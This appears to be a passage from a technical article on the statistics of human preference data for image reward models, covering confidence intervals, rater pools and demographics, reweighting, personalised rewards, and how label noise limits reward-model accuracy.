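*Q-Eval-100K* (Zhang, Kou and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 60,000 generated images and 40,000 videos, which raters scored separately for visual quality and match to the prompt. Each training item has at least three ratings per criterion and each test item at least 12, which makes 960,000 ratings in all. Half of them went to the test set, which holds a fifth of the items. This division is sensible if a model can average out rating errors over many similar training images, because errors in test scores are not averaged out this way. The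 paper also lists 420,000 ratings for the 20,000 images of AIGIQA-20K, or 21 per image.

For TIQA, a study of lettering in generated images, Koltsov and colleagues collected at least 50 ratings per item. Their model's predictions had a correlation of 0.942 with the average scores of lettering crops. If the crops' true quality has a standard deviation of one point, a perfect model would reach about 0.99, so their model could still improve. With three ratings per crop, a perfect model would have reached only about 0.91, and nobody could have reliably measured a correlation of 0.942.

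### Intervals for a vote share

Preference pairs produce votes instead of ratings, so the quantity to estimate is the share of the population that prefers one image. The textbook interval for a share fails in the same way as the interval for a mean: nine votes out of nine give 100% ± 0. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every population share that is statistically compatible with the observed votes. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ votes, with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

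$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

When the vote is unanimous, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$. Nine votes out of nine give a lower limit of 9/12.84, or 70%, and 19 out of 19 give 83%. A single vote gives only 21%, so a training label in HPD v2 or Pick-a-Pic, on its own, is compatible with almost four-fifths of the population preferring the other image.

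Image pairs need far more votes when voters are closely divided. If 69% of voters choose one image, 27 votes are enough for the confidence interval to exclude an even split. At 60% it takes 97 votes, and at 55% it takes 385.

### HPDv3's confidence thresholds

Each pair in HPDv3 has 9 to 19 votes. Ma and colleagues give a threshold of 90% agreement in their general description of the dataset, but 95% confidence when they describe training. These may be two separate filters, but the paper never defines confidence, and the number of votes a pair needs depends heavily on the definition.

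| Possible meaning of the threshold | Of 9 votes, for 90% | Of 9 votes, for 95% | Of 19 votes, for 90% | Of 19 votes, for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That share of the raters agree | 9 | 9 | 18 | 19 |
| The winner has majority support in the population, with that confidence | 7 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| At least that share of the population agrees, by the Wilson lower limit | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

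No pair in HPDv3 has enough votes to show that 90% of the population agrees. That would take 35 raters even if their votes were unanimous, and showing 95% agreement would take 73.

The share of raters who agreed can't fully explain the confidence scores either. The pair on which eight of nine raters agreed has a confidence score of 0.98, which matches a standard significance test. If the population were evenly split, at least eight of nine raters would choose a given image 2% of the time, and one minus 2% is 0.98. Ma and colleagues' other example does not fit this test. It has a confidence score of 0.95 and lists "19/19 users (94.7%)", although 94.7% is 18 out of 19. The test would give more than 0.999 for either count. The examples also list capability scores for some raters, so the team may have weighted the votes by rater.

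If confidence refers to majority support, a pair that splits 14 to 5 qualifies for training. The labels would usually match the preference of most of the population, but many would come from pairs on which a quarter of the population disagrees. This reading is also easier to reconcile with the dataset's average convergence of 76.5%.

The varying number of votes raises another problem because Ma and colleagues don't explain how they decided when to stop adding raters. If they checked each pair after nine votes and kept adding raters, up to 19, until the confidence reached 95%, an evenly split pair would pass about 16% of the time, compared with 4% with a single check after nine votes. In that case, a fixed number of votes or a stricter threshold for the early checks would have kept the error rate down.

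### Intervals for Bradley–Terry scores

When votes link many images or generators, researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model and rank everything by score. The scores depend on one another, since a win over a strong opponent is worth more than a win over a weak one, so a separate interval for each vote share is not enough. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which uses the collected votes as a stand-in for the population:

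1. Draw votes at random from the dataset, putting each back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some votes will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to the new set, with the average score fixed at zero so that the fits are comparable.
3. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of each score.

For a ranking, the interval on the score gap between two neighbours is more useful than their separate intervals, and it can be computed from the same 1,000 fits. With only two images, a formula gives the interval. If seven of ten raters choose the elf-eared cat, the score gap is 0.85 and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}$, or 0.69. The interval runs from −0.5 to 2.2, so the population might still prefer the blurry cat. With 70 votes out of 100, the interval runs from 0.42 to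 1.27.

The bootstrap doesn't work well when votes are unanimous. An image that wins all nine of its comparisons also wins every comparison in each redrawn set, so the interval can't reflect the chance of a loss. The image's Bradley–Terry score is also infinite. Researchers can address this by slightly penalizing extreme scores or by adding a fraction of an imaginary vote to each side.

Readers can easily mistake other kinds of spread for a confidence interval. Kirstain and colleagues used 14,000 user preferences to rate 45 generator settings with Elo, a chess rating system that updates scores after each result. They report a correlation of 0.790 ± 0.054 between ratings based on users' choices and ratings based on PickScore's choices. The ±0.054 comes from shuffling the same votes into 50 different orders, because Elo depends on the order. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes at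 once doesn't depend on order, so shuffling would give a spread of zero, even though the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes would remain.

In the HPS v2 benchmark, Wu and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 1.4 a score of 27.26 ± 0.156 for animation prompts and version 2.0 a score of 27.48 ± 0.174. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten groups of 80 prompts. The standard errors of the two averages are about a third as large, 0.05 and 0.06, so the gap of 0.22 is probably not due to the choice of prompts, even though the ranges overlap. It could still reflect errors in the reward model, which these figures don't measure.

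### Labels that depend on one another

All these calculations assume that each vote is independent. Votes from the same ranking, prompt or person usually have something in common, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand votes from unrelated sources. For clusters of $m$ labels in which any two labels have a correlation of $\rho$, statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

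$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

HPD v2's 645,090 training comparisons come from 107,515 rankings of four images, with six comparisons per ranking. A generator with one image in a ranking appears in three of the six. If the four images are equally good and the rater orders them at random, the correlation between any two of these three results is 1/3, because an image that beats one rival is probably near the top and likely to beat another. The design effect for the generator's win rate is therefore 1 + 2 × 1/3, or 1.67, so the three comparisons give as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

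Dependence between labels from the same person can matter far more. If the 50 labellers of HPD v2 shared the training set equally, each supplied about 12,900 labels. Suppose a researcher uses these labels to estimate how often people choose the glossier of two images, and two choices by the same labeller have a correlation of just 0.01. The design effect is then 130, so the 645,090 labels give about as much precision as 5,000 independent labels. For a share of 60%, the interval widens from ±0.1 points to ±1.4.

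Additional labels from the same 50 people would hardly help, because the effective number of labels can't exceed the number of labellers divided by $\rho$ (here, $50/\rho = 5{,}000$). Recruiting more labellers from the same population would help, because each labeller's taste is a random draw from that population. Outside researchers can't estimate $\rho$ or correct for it, because the training data lack labeller identifiers.

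In Pick-a-Pic, the clusters also vary widely in size. The average prompt has about 16 pairs, but 34.9% of the pairs share a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. The totals that Wu and colleagues and Kirstain and colleagues report imply that these frequent prompts average about 115 pairs each, and the rest about 11. When clusters are unequal, $m$ should be the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen pair belongs to, which is at least 47 here. With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is at least 3.3, so the 583,747 training pairs carry as much information as at most about 177,000 independent pairs. Using the simple average of 16 would give a design effect of 1.7.

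The winning image also stays on screen for the next comparison, so one unusual judgement can produce several labels in a row. If a user prefers a picture because it resembles their own cat, and chooses it over five new images that most people would have preferred, the dataset records five labels that differ from the majority, all with the same cause.

Researchers can account for the dependence between votes in a bootstrap by resampling whole clusters instead of single votes. For Pick-a-Pic, they would resample users, each with all of their prompts and choices. Each resample then preserves the dependence between a user's votes, so researchers don't need to estimate $\rho$.

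### How certain is PickScore's result?

Kirstain and colleagues avoided most of this dependence by using 500 test pairs, each with a different prompt from a different user, so the simple formulas apply. They call PickScore's performance superhuman because it scored 70.5% on these pairs, against 68.0% for the human judges.

The standard error of 70.5% on 500 pairs is $\sqrt{0.705 \times 0.295/500}$, or 2.0 points, so the interval is about ±4 points, from 66.4% to 74.3%. The human score is well inside that range. Because ties earn half a point, the scores vary a little less than this formula assumes, but the interval would still be around ±3.5 points if a fifth of the pairs earned half a point.

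The paper reports PickScore's result as 70.5 ± 0.142. The ± 0.142 describes the variation between three training runs with different random seeds, all tested on the same 500 pairs. It shows that retraining changes the result little, but not how the result would change with other prompts and users.

The human score is uncertain too. Treated as independent results, the two scores differ by 2.5 ± 5.7 points. But both sides judged the same pairs, and some pairs are hard for everyone, so a paired test is more suitable. Without ties, it would ignore the pairs that both sides got right or both got wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only PickScore got right and $c$ the number that only the humans got right. McNemar's test then compares

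$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

with 1.96. A lead of 2.5 points on 500 pairs makes $b-c$ equal to 12.5, with the half coming from ties. For that lead to be significant, $b+c$ would have to be 40 or less, which means that PickScore and the humans could differ in correctness on at most 8% of the pairs. This seems unlikely, given that two people typically disagree on about a third of pairs when the images are of similar quality. If the two sides differed on 30%, $z$ would be about 1.0. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2.5 points would then need around 3,800 pairs.

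A proper paired test would require PickScore's answer and the human answer for every pair, with ties scored as half points, and a record of which person gave each human answer. If a few friends judged most of the pairs, their individual tastes would add uncertainty that McNemar's formula leaves out. The paper gives only the totals, which support the weaker conclusion that PickScore predicts users' choices about as well as other people do. PickScore's lead over CLIP-H, the general image-text model it started from, is much better supported, at 9.7 points with an unpaired interval of about ±6.

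Later comparisons on the Pick-a-Pic test set have the same problem. Ma and colleagues report 72.8% for HPSv3 against 70.5% for PickScore. They also describe the improvement from a new loss function as significant, although accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.8%. If they used the same 500 pairs, the net gain is 11 pairs. A paired test would be more likely to detect this gain, because two versions of one model probably make many of the same mistakes. But the gain would be statistically significant only if one version was right and the other wrong on no more than 31 pairs.

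## Who the raters are

A confidence interval describes the population the raters came from. The people who will use the generator may come from a different population with different tastes. How much that matters depends on who the raters were and how much tastes differ between groups.

### What is known about the pools

HPD v2 has the fullest description of its raters. Wu and colleagues list 32 women and 25 men. Thirteen were aged 18 to 25, 37 were 25 to 35, and seven were older. Fifty had a college or university education. Labellers earned 20 yuan an hour and checkers earned 25, which suggests that they lived in China, but the paper doesn't name a country. Wu and colleagues call them experts in one table, but in the text they call them average annotators with no special training in art. They acknowledge that relying on 57 people may have biased the dataset.

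For ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues report that 95.8% of the annotators had at least a college-level education, but don't give their number, ages or genders. There must have been at least 24, because no smaller group can produce that percentage. The guidelines mention "the Chinese cultural environment" and supply machine translations of the prompts into Chinese. Annotators who didn't recognise a Western artist or style could look it up with an image search. Many of them were therefore judging images against a translation of someone else's prompt, in a style that might have been new to them.

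Pick-a-Pic's users needed a Gmail or Discord account, and Kirstain and colleagues publish no demographics for them. Some users contributed far more than others. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the 631 users with the most pairs, the least active of whom has between 61 and 70 pairs. If nobody else in the training set has more than 70, the other 3,744 users supplied at most about 262,000 of the 583,747 pairs. So 14% of the users supplied at least 55% of the labels, or roughly half if the 2026 paper left ties out of its counts. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore mostly learns the taste of very active enthusiasts.

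Ma and colleagues describe HPDv3's raters by their skill, since recruits had to match professional artists' choices. The Midjourney part of the dataset comes from Discord users of that generator, which artists favour, according to the paper.

None of these pools is a random sample of the public, or of the people who use image generators today. This matters because people like different pictures.

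### Group differences in harm ratings

The most carefully balanced evidence on group differences concerns harm. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings from 637 people on Prolific, a recruitment site for paid study participants. The team recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of gender (two groups), age (three) and ethnicity (five). Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 generated images on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

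The images came from a collection that people built by trying to make generators produce unsafe pictures. The team favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the groups may differ more than they would on ordinary images.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 (safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). The two papers appear to analyse the same ratings, so they should count as one study.

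| Group | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Gen X (44 and over) | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Millennials (28 to 43) | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Gen Z (18 to 27) | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

The team also estimated how often a member of one group would give a higher score than a member of another, where 0.5 means no difference. For harm to the rater, the figure was 0.55 for women against men, 0.57 for Black raters against white raters, and 0.503 for Gen Z against Gen X. All three differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, though the last is too small to matter in practice.

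The age result may not be significant if the test treated one person's 50 ratings as independent. If any two of those ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the 31,980 ratings carry as much information as about 2,000 independent ones. The standard errors would then be about 0.013 for gender, 0.020 for the ethnic comparison and 0.016 for age. The gender and ethnic differences would still be clear, but the age difference would be too small to distinguish from noise.

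Even the clear differences between groups are small compared with the variation within each group. If the scores were normally distributed, 0.55 would correspond to a gap of 0.18 standard deviations, and gender would explain less than 1% of the variance. These figures are only rough because harm scores cluster at zero, but knowing a rater's gender evidently helps little in predicting that rater's next score.

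Combinations of traits mattered more than single traits. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that a group's members agree with each other more than with other raters. The ratio was 1.04 for Gen Z raters and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.39 for Black Gen Z raters. It was only 1.06 for Black Gen X raters. A pool could have the right share of each age group and each ethnicity and still miss young Black raters' views if most of its Black raters were over 44.

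Raters' judgments can also differ with training. For about 25% of the images, most raters trained in a safety policy judged the image safe, but the untrained pool judged it unsafe. Part of that gap arises because the team used the higher of each untrained rater's two harm scores.

### Age, gender and country in CulturalFrames

Cultural fit is closer to preference than harm is, because it partly depends on whether the picture matches the prompt. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) used four generators to make 3,637 images of everyday scenes from ten countries, such as a family meal in Poland. Three people from the country shown rated each image and scored how well it matched the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1.

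Raters aged 18 to 24 gave an average score of 0.75 for prompt match, those aged 25 to 44 gave 0.74, and those over 45 gave 0.68. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 0.07, compared with 0.01 when the team split the ratings at random. The gap between genders was 0.02.

The age gap warrants caution because Chile alone contributes about half of it in a simple average over the ten countries, and Chile's whole pool was 35 people with an average age of 31. The oldest raters there averaged 0.45 and the youngest 0.77.

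The other reason is that the team split ratings rather than people. A random split scatters each strict rater's scores over all the groups, so strict and lenient raters cancel out. In the comparison by age, a strict 50-year-old's scores all land in the oldest group. Suppose 40 raters were over 45, 120 were under 25, and people's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. The gap between the two groups would then have a standard error of 0.027 from the choice of people alone. A gap of 0.07 would still be notable, but much less so than the comparison with 0.01 suggests. Shuffling the age labels among the raters within each country would give a fairer baseline.

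The overall gender gap is small, but there are larger gaps in opposite directions in Chile and China. Chilean women scored prompt match at 0.80 and Chilean men at 0.68, while Chinese women scored it at 0.60 and Chinese men at 0.70. These gaps could reflect real differences or chance in who signed up.

Raters in Asian countries tended to give lower scores, including for image quality. But each country's raters saw only images of their own country, so the generators may just be worse at depicting Japan than Brazil. People from several countries would have to rate the same images to show whether some raters are stricter or some images are worse.

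### From ratings to choices

Neither study asked people which of two images they preferred, and groups that give different ratings may still make the same choices. If women rate every image 0.23 points more harmful than men do, both groups still put any two images in the same order. Preference labels differ between groups only if the gap in their ratings is larger for one image in a pair than for the other, which the average ratings in the table can't show. The agreement ratios are better evidence, but they divide one low number by another, since overall agreement in DIVE was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

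People also have a direct stake in a picture that stereotypes them, which they don't have in a picture of a cat with horns. Group differences in harm ratings are therefore weak evidence about taste in composition or colour.

CulturalFrames bears more directly on preference, but it mostly shows a difference in knowledge. Chinese raters marked down a picture of a Laba Festival feast because it showed the wrong porridge. One of them explained that Laba porridge needs at least eight ingredients. Raters from elsewhere would miss the mistake. Nayak and colleagues suspect that HPD v2's reward model predicted the CulturalFrames raters' overall scores poorly because HPD v2's raters and prompts lacked variety. They didn't test this, and the two datasets also differed in their images and in the question raters were asked.

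### Separating groups from individuals

To measure group differences in preference, a researcher has to separate them from individual taste and from the peculiarities of the images. A mixed model does this with a term for each. Suppose the question is whether older people care less for glossy images. For rater $i$, who belongs to group $g$, and pair $j$,

$$P(i \text{ chooses A in pair } j) = \sigma\big(v_j + (\beta + \gamma_g + u_i)\,x_j\big)$$

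Here $x_j$ is how much glossier image A is than image B, and $v_j$ covers everything else that makes one of the two more attractive. The population's average taste for gloss is $\beta$, the group's departure from it is $\gamma_g$, and the person's departure from the group is $u_i$. The model treats $u_i$ and $v_j$ as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies.

Without $u_i$, a few prolific raters can pass for a group effect. In HPD v2, seven people were over 35 and 50 were probably under. If individual taste for gloss has a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of

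$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{7} + \frac{0.8^2}{50}} \approx 0.32$$

A gap would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, even if every person labeled a million pairs. A gap that size is the difference between choosing the glossier image 50% and 65% of the time.

The model also needs people from different groups to judge the same images, and a record of who gave each label. Neither HPD v2 nor Pick-a-Pic is sufficient, because HPD v2 has demographics but no rater identifiers on its training labels, and Pick-a-Pic has identifiers but no demographics. DIVE's design would work if raters saw ordinary pairs and said which image they preferred. It would also be fairly inexpensive, since 637 raters at $22.50 each cost about $14,300.

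### Reweighting a skewed pool

A developer who knows how groups differ can correct for a skewed pool by giving more weight to the groups it underrepresents. Each vote gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of the target population}}{\text{group's share of the pool}}$$

This example uses invented votes from a pool of 57 raters with HPD v2's age split. All 57 compare a glossy image with a plain one, and 60% of the generator's intended users are assumed to be over 35.

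| Age group | Votes for glossy | Votes for plain | Share of pool | Share of users | Weight per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30 | 20 | 88% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Over 35 | 2 | 5 | 12% | 60% | 4.89 |

The glossy image wins in the unweighted pool, with 32 of 57 votes (56%). Weighting lowers its share to 41% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 29%), so the users' majority label is the plain image.

But this correction depends on seven people. The weighted share has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 20% to 62%. The glossy image could still be the users' favourite. The 57 weighted votes give about as precise an estimate as 18 equally weighted ones would.

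Reweighting cannot represent a group that is missing from the pool, because there are no votes to weight. It can also fail when the group is present but its members are unusual. Seven contractors over 35 at a labelling firm, for example, may not share the taste of other people over 35. If taste depends on how many generated images someone has already seen rather than on age, weighting by age adjusts for the wrong variable. Reweighting also cannot remove a preference that all groups share, such as one about how the people in a picture should look.

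Most training pairs have only one vote, so weighting can't reverse their labels. It can only change how much each pair counts in the training loss. A developer using Pick-a-Pic could at least give every user the same total weight. This requires no demographic data and would stop the most active users from outvoting everyone else, but it would increase random error because users with only a few labels would count as much as those with hundreds.

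### One averaged target or personal reward models

Even a perfectly representative pool contains people who disagree. A developer can train on the average of their tastes or try to learn each person's.

The average works for a new user with no history, and it pools evidence about faults that nearly everybody dislikes, such as a third arm. Wu and colleagues argue that a model trained on many people's choices captures the general tendency better than a single person can. Their model, HPS v2, predicted 83.3% of the test labels, while one rater's choices matched another's 78.1% of the time.

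Tuning exaggerates a small majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer glossy images, which gives those images a score lead of 0.41, and the original generator makes glossy and plain images equally often. The best tuned generator multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the image's score and $\beta$ is the drift penalty. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, 98% of its images are glossy. The other 40% of people almost never get what they like, even though the reward model describes the population correctly.

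*Personalize at Test Time* takes the personal route. A vision-language model first checked 50,000 images for some 500 attributes, such as art style and mood. A second network compressed these into 50 dimensions, and a third learned to score any image on each of them. A user's reward is then a weighted sum of the 50 scores, with weights that split into a shared and a personal part:

$$r_u(c,x) = (G + b_u)^\top s(c,x)$$

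$s(c,x)$ contains the 50 scores, $G$ contains the weights common to all users, and $b_u$ is how far user $u$'s weights depart from $G$. Training penalises large departures, so a user's weights can move far from the average only when that user has recorded many choices.

On pairs held out from training, the personal models predicted 77.1% of choices, against 69.5% for a model with the same weights for everyone. The advantage was between 5.5 and 7.9 points whether users had a dozen training pairs or more than 60. Random error in a person's labels can't be predicted from that person's other labels, so about a quarter of the shared model's mistakes appear to come from ignoring stable differences in individual taste.

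That estimate is probably too high. The paper describes holding out pairs but doesn't mention keeping each prompt's pairs together. Because consecutive pairs in Pick-a-Pic share an image, a test pair may contain a picture that the same user already chose in the training data. A model could then do well partly by memorizing which pictures a user liked. Holding out whole prompts would show how much of the gain comes from learning the user's taste. The 631 users are also the most active ones, and the method may work less well for people who care less about generated images.

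The evidence that users would like the results is weaker. The team used each personal reward to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5, without changing its weights, and the steered image won 63.0% of comparisons with the unsteered one. But the users never saw the images. GPT-5.5, a language model, judged them using a taste profile it had written from ten of the user's recorded choices.

Personal models have other drawbacks. They depend on a record of each person's choices. According to the paper, these records may reveal sensitive information, and personalised images may reinforce a user's prejudices.

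Xu and colleagues suggest training a variety of reward models because a single one can't represent the range of human aesthetics. If taste varies the way harm ratings do, splitting users by age or gender would leave most of the variation within each group. Grouping users by the images they have chosen seems more promising, and Pick-a-Pic already has the user identifiers needed to do this.

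## What reward models learn from noisy labels

A reward model learns people's preferences from single choices that are often wrong, whoever supplies the labels. If the errors are random, the model can still learn which image people prefer, but its scores end up too close together.

### Random flips

Suppose a share $P$ of careful raters prefer image A to image B, and a random slip reverses each label with probability $e$. A label favours A if the rater prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does:

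$$P_{\text{label}} = P(1-e) + (1-P)e = e + (1-2e)P$$

With $P = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, 74% of labels favour A. A reward model trained on enough of them learns a score gap of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, about half the correct gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, but A still scores higher. The order of the scores is correct for any pair as long as $e$ is below 0.5, because A then wins most labels exactly when most careful raters prefer it.

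| Careful raters who prefer A | Correct score gap | Labels for A, with $e = 0.2$ | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 69% | 0.80 | 61% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Labeling mistakes shrink large reward gaps the most. If raters accidentally reverse a fifth of the labels, no image can win more than 80% of its comparisons with another, so the learned reward gap between two images can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. Raters also have to label a close pair more times to identify the preferred image with the same confidence. If a fraction $e$ of labels are reversed, they need $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, which is about 2.8 times as many when $e$ is 0.2.

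*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that if a reward model agrees closely enough with noisy labels, it will also, with high probability, agree with the true order.

The compression can still change the order of images that nobody compared directly. Suppose image A has a true score of 4 and raters compared it only with an image that scores 0. With $e = 0.2$, that gap shrinks to 1.32. Image B has a true score of 3, and a chain of three comparisons, each with a gap of 1, links it to the same zero-scoring image. Each of those gaps shrinks to 0.57, so B scores 1.71 and ranks above A. This reversal is less likely in HPD v2, where raters ranked all the images in a group against one another.

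A developer who knows $e$ can avoid the compression by building the flips into the model's predictions. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives the same formula as CrowdBT, with $1-e$ in place of the rater's reliability. The correction restores the size of the gaps but not the information lost to the flips. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested a noise-corrected loss on chatbot replies. The trained model's win rate over the starting model was 81.4% with no added flips, 78.9% at a flip rate of 20% and 72.6% at 40%.

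### Errors that depend on the images

Raters make some mistakes more often than others. In images, a hurried rater is more likely to miss a sixth finger than an ugly colour. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), a paper on text, accounts for such differences by letting the probability that a label is flipped depend on the content and on how the two responses are related.

Suppose careful raters choose the image with better hands 90% of the time, other things being equal, and the one with better colour 82% of the time. The correct reward gaps, in log-odds, are 2.20 for hands and 1.52 for colour, so hands matter more. If raters get hands wrong with probability 0.35 and colour with probability 0.05, the learned gaps are 0.49 for hands and 1.31 for colour. A reward model that adds these gaps will score an image with good colour above one with good hands, even though it correctly orders pairs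 that differ in only one of the two. Labels on pairs where one image has better hands and the other has better colour may not help much, because the same raters overlook the hands there too.

Errors can also favour one side. Suppose 45% of careful raters prefer a glossy image and 55% a plain one. If haste turns 30% of the votes for plain into votes for glossy, but only 5% of the votes for glossy into votes for plain, the glossy image gets 59% of the labels. The majority preference is reversed even though both error rates are well below 50%. Because the raters share this bias, collecting more labels would only reinforce the reward model's error.

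### Experiments on label quality

The direct evidence on how noisy labels affect reward models comes from work on text. No published experiment seems to have flipped a known share of image preference labels and measured the accuracy of the resulting reward model.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the training labels in four datasets of chatbot replies. Their reward models, with 350 million to seven billion parameters, kept 79% to 95% of their accuracy. Guessing already scores 50%, so a model that drops from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its lead over guessing. The models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 50%, as the flip formula implies.

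In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies after flipping 10% to 50% of the preference labels. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the model disagreed with one trained on unflipped labels about the winner in 11% of test pairs. Some of those disagreements may be ordinary variation between training runs. The average score gap between the two replies halved at a flip rate of 16% in a small model and 33% in a larger one. The formula predicts 25% for close pairs and less for clear ones, so the larger model did better than expected, though Wu estimated the 16% and 33% figures from a curve fitted to only five flip rates.

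In that experiment, the correlation between a reply's length and its score also rose from 0.16 with unflipped labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped, which the formula doesn't predict. The random errors made the model rely more on a superficial feature. Label errors might similarly make an image reward model rely more on brightness or sharpness, but this is untested.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Real raters would do less damage on the close pairs, because people who can't decide get only about half of them wrong.

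*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the labels in a text dataset with random ones, and accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. If the labels had only two values, replacing half of them at random would flip 25% of all the labels.

The closest visual experiment used video. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) found that annotators were inconsistent on 471 of 1,638 samples for action consistency and on 703 for motion effects. Accuracy rose steadily as the team replaced the noisy labels with calibrated ones for 150 samples, then 300, then all of them. For images, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) flipped 10% of comparisons while tuning a generator but did not measure a reward model's accuracy.

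The closest evidence for image reward models comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained the same seven-billion-parameter vision-language model separately on each of the three 2023 datasets. The table compares each version's accuracy with that of the smaller reward model originally built on the same dataset.

| Dataset used for training and testing | Original reward model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
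| Pick-a-Pic | 70.5% (PickScore) | 70.6% |
| ImageRewardDB | 65.1% (ImageReward) | 65.5% |
| HPD v2 | 83.3% (HPS v2) | 82.3% |

The larger model brought almost no improvement, which suggests that the labels limit accuracy more than the model does. Training on a mixture of all the datasets and HPDv3 raised the three scores to 72.8%, 66.8% and 85.4%. But the mixture also had more pairs, newer images and different raters, so this result doesn't show that cleaner labels caused the gain.

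### How noisy test labels limit accuracy

Wrong labels in a test set lower the measured accuracy even of a perfect model. If a model picks the majority's choice on a share $m$ of pairs, and a test label matches the majority with probability $q$, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = mq + (1-m)(1-q)$$

This assumes that the model makes mistakes no more often on pairs with wrong labels than on other pairs. With $q = 0.75$, a perfect model scores 75% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, so a real difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 5.

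In ImageRewardDB, the agreement rate of 65.3% implies that a single label is right at most 77.7% of the time. If the test labels are typical, a perfect model's expected score is also at most 77.7%. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) reached 67.4% in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, or 67.7% when they averaged three answers from their model.

Other researchers estimate the limit from people's performance, which can set it too low. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, five raters judged each pair. The paper gives 74.1% as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but calculates it as the winning side's share of all five votes, which includes the rater's own. In a 3–2 split, each rater on the winning side faces a 2–2 tie among the others, and each rater on the losing side is outvoted 3–1. If ties count half, a rater matches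 the others 30% of the time on such a pair, not the 60% that the paper's method gives.

One rater's accuracy is not an upper limit on a model's accuracy. If 70% of people prefer one image, another rater matches the majority of a five-person panel 63% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular image matches it 84% of the time. *TASTE* accepts this and offers a second limit, which assumes perfect answers for clear pairs and guesses for 3–2 splits. It treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect.

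*UrbanAlign* (2026) randomly split the voters on street photographs into two halves and compared the halves' majority choices. The halves agreed on which street looked safer for 81.6% of pairs, and the paper's model scored 81.8%. *UrbanAlign* takes this to suggest that the category is fully solved within the margin of noise, but a better model is still possible because both halves make errors. By the agreement formula used earlier for single raters, each half could be right up to 90% of the time.

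A cleaner test uses pairs on which many people agree. Gambashidze and colleagues selected the 5,139 pairs with the clearest majorities and at least 20 votes each, all with images from newer generators. Their best model scored 76%. Labels on these pairs should rarely be wrong, so most of the remaining 24 points must be the model's own errors. It may have made some of these errors because they trained it on the older images of HPD v2.

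### HPS v2 against one rater and against the crowd

A reward model trained on many people's labels can predict a rater's choice better than another rater can, because the errors in the labels partly cancel out. If 70% of people prefer one image in every pair, two randomly chosen raters will agree 58% of the time on average, while a model that always predicts the majority choice will match a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time.

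| Comparison | Expected match |
|---|---|
| One rater with another rater | 58% |
| One rater with the majority | 70% |
| Perfect model with one rater's label | 70% |
| Perfect model with the majority | 100% |

The reward model is no better at judging images than the people who labeled its training data. It outperforms a single rater only because it always picks the image the majority prefers, while a rater picks that image 70% of the time.

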